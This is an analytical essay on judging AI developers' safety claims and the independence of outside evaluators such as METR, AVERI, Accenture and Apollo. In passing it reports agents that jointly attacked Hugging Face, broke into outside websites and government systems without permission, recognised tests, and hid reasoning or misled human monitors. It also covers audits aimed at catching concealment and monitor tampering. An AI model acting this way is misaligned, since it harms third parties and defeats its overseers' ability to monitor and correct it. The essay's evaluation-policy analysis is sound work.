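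Work inside the company can also settle claims about behaviour in real use, if the evaluator has enough time. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how its agents had come to attack Hugging Face together. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice because the data they first received was limited. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that they had used AI to analyse the transcripts, and that it was the same model responsible for some of the bad behaviour. The commenter thought this might be acceptable for now but would fail badly if the models really were scheming together. Investigators with six days may have little choice but to use AI, but relying on that model is a reason to trust them more on what the agents did than on whether anything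 else was hidden in the records.

Outsiders also need inside access to check claims that a company followed rules about its private conduct. For example, a framework may require a company to finish certain checks before release, and outsiders can only tell whether it finished them by reading the decision records and talking to the people involved.

### AVERI's four AI Assurance Levels

Reports of outside testing rarely make clear how much the testers could have missed. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. A level measures how confident auditors can be in their conclusion, whether or not it is favourable, so an audit at a high level could find that a company's safeguards are terrible.

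| Level | What auditors get | What they can detect | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with several versions of one system, its raw reasoning, and some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
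| AAL-2, moderate | Months with several systems, including some of their inner workings, plus samples of training logs, incident records and staff across the company | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; practices that depart from policy | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years of continuous monitoring, full access to every model, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
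| AAL-4, very high | Permanent checks by several independent teams, including tests of the computer hardware and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The levels also differ in what the auditors have to take on trust. At AAL-1 they accept most of what the company tells them. At AAL-2 they assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 they trust that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 should satisfy someone who expects the company to cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues suggest that it might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

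An AAL-1 audit is enough to make a company's claim about one model more believable, but it supports few conclusions about the company as a whole. Auditors can assess the system they examined correctly and still misjudge the danger because the risk is elsewhere. For example, the public model may be well controlled while staff use a riskier version internally. Or the public service may be secure while the model's weights are stored on a poorly protected server, where a thief could take them and run the model without any of its safeguards.

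Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they knew of only a few assessments that reached AAL-1, including an earlier METR review of an Anthropic sabotage report. They thought AAL-2 would be practical by the middle of the year, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if people invested heavily in the methods. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic that autumn. Its work had some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and months of work with internal data, but focused on the pace of research.

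The levels are still a proposal, and the costs are loose estimates. But they give readers a quick way to spot an overstatement. Auditors who spent three weeks with one model might reasonably say they found no evidence that it could help with new kinds of cyberattack, but they would have no basis for saying that the company is safe.

### What access costs

Developers have some good reasons to limit access. Every outsider who holds a secret is another target for thieves, and evaluators can make mistakes. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers found an app that a METR researcher had built with AI and accidentally left exposed. They stole a key to public models from it and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own evaluations use so much computing that odd errors seemed normal.

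The May incident could have been more serious. Attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models were probing METR's systems while a flaw in one of them left a database of unpublished data reachable. METR had mistakenly put some output from sensitive models in that database. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR believes the attackers never found it. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have also taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. Still, wider access means more places where secrets can leak.

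Protecting those secrets also limits what an evaluator can say in public. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the people evaluating a model can see what it writes, and staff who comment on a developer must use only public information. These rules are sensible for people who handle trade secrets, but they mean an evaluator's staff may know something relevant to a public argument and be unable to mention it.

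Developers may also worry that a shared auditor will pass their ideas to competitors, and export laws can restrict which foreign nationals see certain material. Companies discussing a merger manage similar risks by letting a separate "clean team" study confidential files and keeping that team out of decisions where the knowledge would give someone an unfair advantage. Software can also let evaluators test AI systems without the evaluator or the developer seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

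Money is a weaker excuse. Anthropic was planning what could be the biggest stock market debut ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and a company of that size can afford a million-dollar audit. Its staff's time is scarcer, because auditors need prompt answers from the same people who are building and securing the next model.

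### Gathering facts or checking the argument

The Frontier Model Forum thinks outsiders should add to a company's internal safety work, not replace it. Outsiders can confirm the company's results, try different methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. The Forum considers them most useful when a model is near or has reached a danger threshold, when a safeguard is new, and in specialised or classified fields. For a model far from any threshold, it suggests a limited check of the company's work may be enough.

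This is a reasonable way to use a small number of skilled evaluators. Its weakness is that the developer normally decides how close the model is. If the developer's tests are too easy to pass, or it interprets the results too generously, it will call for a thorough outside assessment too late. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed an early warning threshold.

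A more basic limit on developers' information advantage is that they may not disclose what they know. METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and, according to KSL, found that the public version understated the acceleration of research. Contracts can also stop an evaluator from disclosing what it learns.

Shlegeris draws a different conclusion from the developers' advantage by distinguishing between producing facts, such as test results, and analysing what they imply. He expects companies to produce nearly all the facts that matter to a risk assessment. The two jobs also take different skills, so someone who is good at breaking into computers need not work for the organization that judges the overall risk. On this view, outsiders should spend most of their effort checking whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion.

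METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report is a good example of how much a reviewer can achieve without needing to test a model. METR decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR thought the survey showed little because of its sample size, its framing and the detail of its questions, and because METR's earlier research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research would speed up substantially at an earlier stage.

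But METR couldn't check all the facts behind the argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the same report relied substantially on private evidence, including internal tests and monitoring, and that METR had seen only some of it. A review can also miss facts that the developer itself doesn't know. In the case of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI didn't know the most important fact for at least a week, so even a perfect review of its argument during that time would have left that fact out.

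Outsiders therefore need to gather some facts themselves, and they can choose the ones a developer is most likely to miss or get wrong. Attacks on safeguards are an obvious choice, because the staff who designed a defence may overlook the same weaknesses when testing it. Auditors can check a sample of the rest. At AAL-2 they would repeat some of the company's tests to see whether it ran them as described, which takes far less work than repeating them all. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors sometimes do.

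## Checking what a developer gains from calling its model safe

A developer sees more of the evidence about its model than anyone else, but it also has the most to lose if that evidence is bad. Anthropic's sales reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $787 million a year earlier, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. The company has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to SpaceX, Amazon and Google for computing power, and it must make many of those payments even if demand falls short. If it delayed a finished model by three months for extra tests, it would lose that model's sales for those months and still owe the payments.

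### Who rewards a reassuring answer

Investors are a newer source of pressure, because bad safety news could hurt a listed company's share price. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, listed its shares in June 2026. Anthropic followed in November, and OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027.

Selling shares also gives a company a reason to admit danger, since shareholders can sue over risks that it hid. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's October filing are about risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS that companies going public commonly list many risks. Developers would probably file similar lists whether their models were safe or dangerous, so the length of the list is weak evidence about the models. Zvi, in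 *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the filing plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

An admission is more useful when it is more specific. In a draft of the filing, Anthropic told investors that its models may recognise when they are being tested, and that this is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the company did not tell investors how much it spends on safety. Anthropic had said earlier that about 6% of its research computing went to safety work in a sample week in July.

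Competition makes delay more expensive, because a developer that stops to fix a problem may lose customers to one that doesn't. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, while Anthropic was not slowing its development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Zvi interprets the share filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

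Developers also have political reasons to call their models safe, at least in Washington under President Trump. Lawmakers have less reason to regulate a developer whose products look safe, and a developer can make enemies by talking about danger. Anthropic warned investors that its public positions on AI safety could bring "political backlash".

These pressures are stronger for some claims than others. A developer wants customers to believe its model is powerful, so it has little reason to understate ordinary abilities such as coding. It has much more reason to understate the chance that the model will misbehave or its safeguards will fail.

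### How a company can mislead without lying

A developer can most easily avoid a bad result by not running the test. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, interviewed ten people from organizations that develop AI models. One, from a for-profit company, said evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product or affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us".

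A company also decides what its assessment covers. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report left out the platforms on which contractors rate and test its models, and the bioweapon filters on those platforms were off at the time. Anthropic didn't know this, so it wasn't lying when it rated the risk as very low. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, similarly complains that the August report leaves hacking out of its main categories of risk and that its main argument about misalignment concerns models that do harm on purpose. Zvi points out that most of what went wrong at OpenAI in July was incidental harm by agents trying to pass a test.

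Companies also set their own danger thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to apply to a model that could "significantly help" attackers. By August it applied only to a model that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Someone told only that the models were below the threshold wouldn't know that they might have crossed the old one.

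There can be good reasons for such a change. Zvi finds it reasonable to treat the new weapons scenario as the main one to worry about, and accepts that companies sometimes need to loosen a rule that turned out to be too strict. But Zvi wants much stronger justification when a release is waiting, and now expects any leading developer to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Zvi also expects these companies to treat an obviously risky model with caution even if it is technically below the threshold. If so, a threshold helps show how a company thinks but doesn't reliably predict what it will do. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute's graders were harsher, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier safety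 commitments.

Framing is harder to check. A company may put a serious doubt on page 60 and a reassuring conclusion in the summary. Zvi says that Anthropic at several points concedes a version of an objection without changing its conclusion. Nothing in such a document is false, but someone who reads only the summary will worry less than someone who reads the whole document.

Finally, a company can publish its safety results late or not at all. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk's xAI's newest model, Grok 4, is missing a key safety report*. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, it had promised to be open about the results of its risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

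Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly attacked xAI over this, as Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. The researchers worked for xAI's competitors, as one of them acknowledged, but anyone could check that the card was missing. Google and OpenAI had also published some cards late, after releasing the models.

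DeepSeek published a system card for its V3.2 model in December 2025, but the card did not mention any safety tests before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* judged that the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but that skipping the tests would still be extremely irresponsible because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models and can't take them back. OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites and systems without permission in June 2026, but the company did not tell the public until late September, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*.

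### What researchers have measured

Reuel and colleagues also compared how much developers and outsiders report about AI's effects on society, such as bias, loss of privacy and environmental costs. They gathered 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 other sources, mostly by outsiders, and scored them from 0 to 3 on seven topics. A 0 meant no evaluation, a 1 a vague mention, a 2 a concrete result with little about the method, and a 3 enough detail to understand the result properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64, with outsiders scoring higher on all seven topics.

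The gap probably makes developers look worse than they are. The outside papers had passed peer review, and most entered the sample because they turned up in a search for one of the topics, whereas a developer's report scored 0 on every topic it left out. The scores also measure detail, so a badly designed test could get a 3 if its designers described it well. The researchers excluded reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, which cover subjects such as biological weapons, so we can't conclude from their results whether outsiders are better at judging catastrophic risks. Some of the researchers disclose that they had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

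Developers' reporting varied by topic and was most consistent on sensitive content, such as hate speech. One interviewee said that companies worry about toxic output because it could damage their reputation. Only 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although companies had already shown that they could report them. According to another interviewee, companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Ten interviews is a small sample, but the interviewees' accounts fit the scores.

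A developer can be open about one subject but not another. Anthropic got the Future of Life Institute's highest grade but averaged 0.51 on social impacts, below OpenAI's 0.74 and Google's 1.30. Outsiders can't always find the missing information themselves, because only the developer knows what it paid its data workers or how much computing power it used.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers a wider range of disclosures. Researchers from Stanford and other universities scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct the findings or disclose more, which raised their scores by nearly 10 points on average. A high score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into responding.

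| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Which outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results, at release, of risk tests it ran before release | 4 |
| Tests of whether its safeguards work | 3 |
| A risk test that outsiders can repeat | 1 |
| How far its training data overlapped with its tests | 0 |

Companies are much more willing to show what their models can do than to show whether their safeguards work. The desire for sales could explain this, but testing a safeguard is also harder than running a standard capability test.

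The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. This exaggerates the decline in openness because the researchers introduced 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and made several of the others harder to satisfy. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. That is better evidence of declining openness, though still imperfect because the researchers contacted a somewhat different group of companies.

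Comparisons within 2025 are more reliable because every company faced the same indicators. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14 and disclosed nothing about risks or how they reduce them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. The researchers suggest that these five want to avoid an embarrassing score but would gain little from an excellent one. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Perhaps business customers ask more questions, though the Index can't show that this is the cause. IBM's score shows that secrecy is largely a choice, at least for a company that isn't racing to build the most capable model.

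### The evidence from drug trials

Neither study measured whether a financial interest changes a developer's conclusions. Medical researchers can test this more directly by comparing trials that a product's maker paid for with trials that it didn't. A 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, which is known for rigorous summaries of medical evidence, covered 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. They found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 27% more likely to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The first figure means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

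The usual checks for flaws in a study's design did not explain the difference. A sponsor can run a trial well and still compare its drug with a weak competitor, or emphasise the outcome that turned out best. Part of the difference could also have an innocent explanation, if companies pay for trials mainly when they already expect the drug to work.

The size of the effect may depend on how much control the sponsor has. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 highly cited trials that were at least partly industry-funded. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Successful trials may attract more citations, so these percentages are probably too high for trials in general.

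The evidence on harms is weaker, which is a problem for anyone applying it to AI safety. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* explains that an earlier edition of the Cochrane review found that sponsored studies were less likely to find harms. The 2017 update, however, found no clear difference.

The parallel with drug trials is good evidence that money can bias published results without anyone inventing data, but we can't use it to estimate how large the bias is in AI. Drug trials follow fairly standard methods, while AI developers design their own tests, set their own thresholds and can change both, so they have more freedom to reach the answer they want.

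Still, self-reports would be useful if their bias were as small as the one in medicine. The evaluator in the earlier worked example reassures people about 40% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones. An equally skilled developer that was 27% more likely to reassure people about a dangerous model might do so for 51% of dangerous models and 99% of harmless ones. Its reassurance would cut the chance of danger from 20% to 11%, compared with 10% for the evaluator's. The developer's reassurance is close to worthless only if the bias is much larger than this or the developer often misses the danger.

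### Why a developer might tell the truth anyway

Developers defend their self-reports partly by arguing that dishonesty would hurt them. If customers or governments catch a company in a lie, nobody may believe its later reports. But fear for its reputation can also keep a company quiet, as Reuel's interviewees described. Concern for reputation encourages honesty mainly when someone else could discover the truth.

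A developer's own staff might dispute its claim that a model is safe. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources spoke to Axios about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. They described models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some employees feared that their leaders would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

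A developer would struggle to keep up a large lie for long with this many insiders willing to talk. But the sources were anonymous, so readers can't judge how much each of them knew. Staff are also less likely to expose a small omission, because few of them may notice it and fewer would risk their jobs to report it.

A developer can also show good faith by giving up something valuable. In late September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The decision cost OpenAI money, since it had paid to develop a model that it then couldn't sell.

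OpenAI may have given up fairly little by withholding the model, however, because it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and could keep selling it. The announcement also came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when looking responsible was especially useful. There is no evidence that OpenAI timed it for that reason, and withholding the model was still the safer decision. But the decision is better evidence that OpenAI has a standard that a model can fail than that it reports every failure.

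### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's admissions in August were more detailed. It said a setting meant for internal use had switched off both its bioweapon filters on the contractor platforms and the logging that could have exposed the problem. Outside vendors had vetted the people with access, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers that Anthropic worries about.

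Anthropic then used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything people had typed on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but it depends on the company's own model having flagged the right conversations. Anthropic itself concluded that there were now more likely to be "other, similar issues unknown to us", and raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low".

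The admission is strong evidence of candour, because outsiders would have struggled to find the gap. Anthropic had also filed confidentially in June to sell shares, so bad news could have cost it money, although a company in that position also has legal reasons not to hide a known problem. Zvi had been sceptical about the value of risk reports but became less so after reading this one, calling it a moderately positive update "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

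The better-known change, to the misalignment rating, was less damaging to Anthropic. The company wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and a reader who sees "low" will still feel reassured. It was more damaging for Anthropic to admit, as Axios reports, that it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model called Model 2 than in earlier ones. Its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models' capabilities.

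Anthropic also published criticism of its own draft. It gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft omitted or misrepresented anything. The model's 24-minute review described the draft as largely faithful, but called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had cut an entire incident, one of the most informative about how its models behave. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway. A model that Anthropic trained is not an independent reviewer, and the body that could have demanded an outside review hadn't done so. Still, readers know from the published criticism that something important is missing.

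### Does candour on one point show honesty on others?

Admitting a problem is some evidence that a developer is candid, and the strength of that evidence depends on whether the company could have kept the problem secret. As an invented example, suppose you think a developer is equally likely to be generally candid or selective about what it publishes. A candid developer publishes 90% of the embarrassing problems that only it knows about, and a selective one publishes 30%. If the developer admits such a problem, the chance that it is candid rises from 50% to 75%. If the problem was about to come out anyway, a candid developer would certainly admit it and a selective one would do so 90% of the time, so the same admission raises the chance to only 53%. The filter gap is the first kind of problem, while OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face is closer to the second.

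Even a company that is selective about what it discloses may find it easy to admit failures it has already fixed. Anthropic had closed the filter gap in April, four months before it published the report. Unsolved problems are harder to admit, because customers and regulators might demand that the company stop and solve them. Anthropic's statement that its tests no longer measure progress and OpenAI's statement that a finished model had failed its standard are therefore more impressive than their length suggests.

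Even an honest company can't report problems it hasn't looked for. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. Zvi notes that the model had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only after OpenAI's troubles prompted it to search its old records. Before that search, Anthropic would have reported no such incidents even if it were entirely honest.

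A developer's admission of an incident also doesn't prove the reassurance it offers alongside. Anthropic told Texas congressman Greg Casar that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented what happened in those three incidents. In a follow-up letter, Casar objected that nobody outside the company can evaluate this claim while Anthropic withholds the logs. The incidents hurt Anthropic's image and the claim about safeguards helps it, so a reader can accept that the incidents happened without accepting that the safeguards would have prevented them.

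## Checking who pays the evaluator and what other ties it has

Outside evaluators don't sell the models they test, but most of them depend in some way on the companies that do. The evaluator in the earlier worked example reassured people about 40% of dangerous models. If fear of losing a client raised that figure to 80%, its reassurance would lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 18%, a smaller drop than the developer's own reassurance produced, which was to 17%.

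### How ties can bend a judgement

A fee is the easiest tie to spot. An evaluator that wants another contract has a reason not to upset the client, especially if that client supplies most of its income. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn that many evaluators are small enough to be vulnerable to this pressure. They also worry about staff who own shares in a developer, perhaps because they used to work there and can't sell yet, and about staff who later take jobs at companies they assessed.

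Researchers have found that the hope of a future job can make people more lenient or stricter in their judgements. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, the analysts had inflated their future employers' ratings relative to those from other agencies. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the US financial regulator who later joined private firms had generally enforced the rules more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. AI developers also hire people who are good at finding flaws, so an evaluator hoping for a job might look hard for problems but be reluctant to embarrass the company in public.

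An evaluator's other business with a developer can matter more than the evaluation fee. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and both firms collapsed after the fraud came out.

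Some ties encourage watchdogs to find danger. Donors are more likely to support a watchdog if they think the problem is serious, and people who fear AI are more likely to want to work for one. Journalists who assess the watchdogs have ties too. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised the limits OpenAI had placed on four evaluators, and disclosed that the magazine's parent organisation was suing OpenAI. Readers can still check the criticism against the evaluators' published terms.

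### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to have outside auditors measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

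The researchers picked 233 of the factories at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to factories at random, and a central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent technicians then repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, a step called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

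Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Even if every violation they reported was real, at least 52 of every 93 factories with a clean report were breaking the limit, so a clean report lowered the chance of a violation from 59% to 56% at best.

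Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some auditing firms worked under both systems, and they kept misreporting at the factories that paid them directly. This suggests that the arrangement mattered more than each firm's honesty.

The factories in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much the readings typically vary.) The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases and these factories could no longer count on a clean report.

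The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show whether central payment would have worked without the back-checks. The scheme would also be harder to copy in AI. A second evaluator can repeat a jailbreak or a capability test, much as a second technician can re-measure a chimney's emissions, but nobody can check a judgement of overall risk that way. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish factories when the reports were bad.

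However, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. This is an important similarity to the old system, because the companies can replace even an evaluator that charges nothing with a more agreeable one.

### Five arrangements in AI

| Watchdog | Money from developers | Other important ties |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None, but free use of their models | Needs developers' cooperation to study unreleased models; has personal links with their staff |
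| AVERI | No developer among its named funders | Donations from current and former developer staff, and from an AI insurer |
| Accenture | Anthropic pays it to evaluate Anthropic | Runs a joint business with Anthropic |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI has said it may pay outside assessors | Joint research with OpenAI |
| UK AI Security Institute | Funded by the UK government | The government wants AI investment and has agreements with developers |

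METR has the strictest funding rules of the four private organizations. METR says it is funded by donations and can't accept any made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. An earlier METR fundraising post was less strict, allowing donations from developers' staff as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR can now afford to be more selective. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

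METR does accept free tokens, the units in which developers charge for using their models. These are probably worth a lot, since METR uses so much computing that it was slow to notice the theft of $600,000 in credits. With its new funding, METR could perhaps pay for the public models it uses, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer doesn't want to provide it.

According to NPR, METR disclosed that free use and its work with nonpublic models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and some people who worked on the evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

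METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes how METR's reliance on the companies affected its work. METR let companies withdraw without an announcement and was slow to object when they wanted something removed. It sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good practice. But a reader who wants to know which of the four companies is most careless should expect METR to be less blunt than an evaluator that needs nothing from them.

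AVERI doesn't carry out audits itself, so it has no clients to lose. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it had raised $7.5 million by January 2026. Some of the money came from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI after seven years at OpenAI, said these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. They may well have donated for that reason, but current employees often own shares in their company and could lose money if a tough standard delayed its products.

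AVERI has another donor with an interest in its work, the AI Underwriting Company, which insures against AI risks and writes standards that auditors could check. AVERI would also become more influential if audits became common. These interests are a reason to be cautious about AVERI's claims on how much auditing the world needs, but don't give it an obvious reason to favour one developer over another.

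Accenture has the clearest conflict of interest. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help businesses use Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Nine months later, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it had chosen Accenture to evaluate its models, test its safeguards and check that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. If Accenture found that Claude was unsafe, its own consultants could find Claude harder to sell.

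Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Accenture reports annual revenue of about $70 billion, so an average of $200 million a year would equal about 0.3% of it. Accenture could earn far more from helping businesses adopt AI, and it would keep that financial interest even if somebody else paid for the evaluations. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this conflict of interest.

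Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work, has tested models for several leading developers and worked for governments. It could lose those clients if it missed a disaster, which gives Accenture a reason to be careful. That may not be enough to ensure a sound evaluation, since Andersen also had a reputation to protect.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its monitoring would catch them. In a 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI wrote that it may pay outside assessors or cover their costs, and that no payment depends on the result. Apollo also has a research relationship with OpenAI to protect, since the two published a joint study in 2025 on training models not to scheme.

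People also move between evaluators and developers. In 2025 Mikita Balesni of Apollo and Tomek Korbak of the UK AI Security Institute led a paper on monitoring AI reasoning. Both later joined OpenAI, which fired them in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. They said they believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. If they are right, former evaluators inside a company can help outsiders find out more, so a friendship between an evaluator and a developer's employee can be a source of information as well as bias.

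Goodfire, another of the four evaluators OpenAI chose, sells tools for studying the inner workings of AI models. It will use its own platform inside OpenAI, so it has a reason to please a possible customer. It also has a tie to one of OpenAI's competitors, Anthropic, which made a small investment in Goodfire in 2025. There is no evidence that either tie has affected Goodfire's findings, but readers should know about both.

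The government funds the UK AI Security Institute, so the institute doesn't need developers' money. But the government has its own reasons to stay friendly with AI companies. In 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using AI in public services, and it wants AI companies to invest in Britain. A minister might dislike a finding that threatened such a deal. The institute has still reported embarrassing results, such as the jailbreaks it found in GPT-5.6.

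These watchdogs are also tied to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence. The UK institute helps fund METR, and the investor Geoff Ralston has given money to both METR and AVERI.

### David Sacks's criticism of METR

In September 2026, Anthropic said it was discussing embedded evaluation with METR. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, responded by questioning METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. That reply addresses who pays METR directly, but not donors who have invested in Anthropic.

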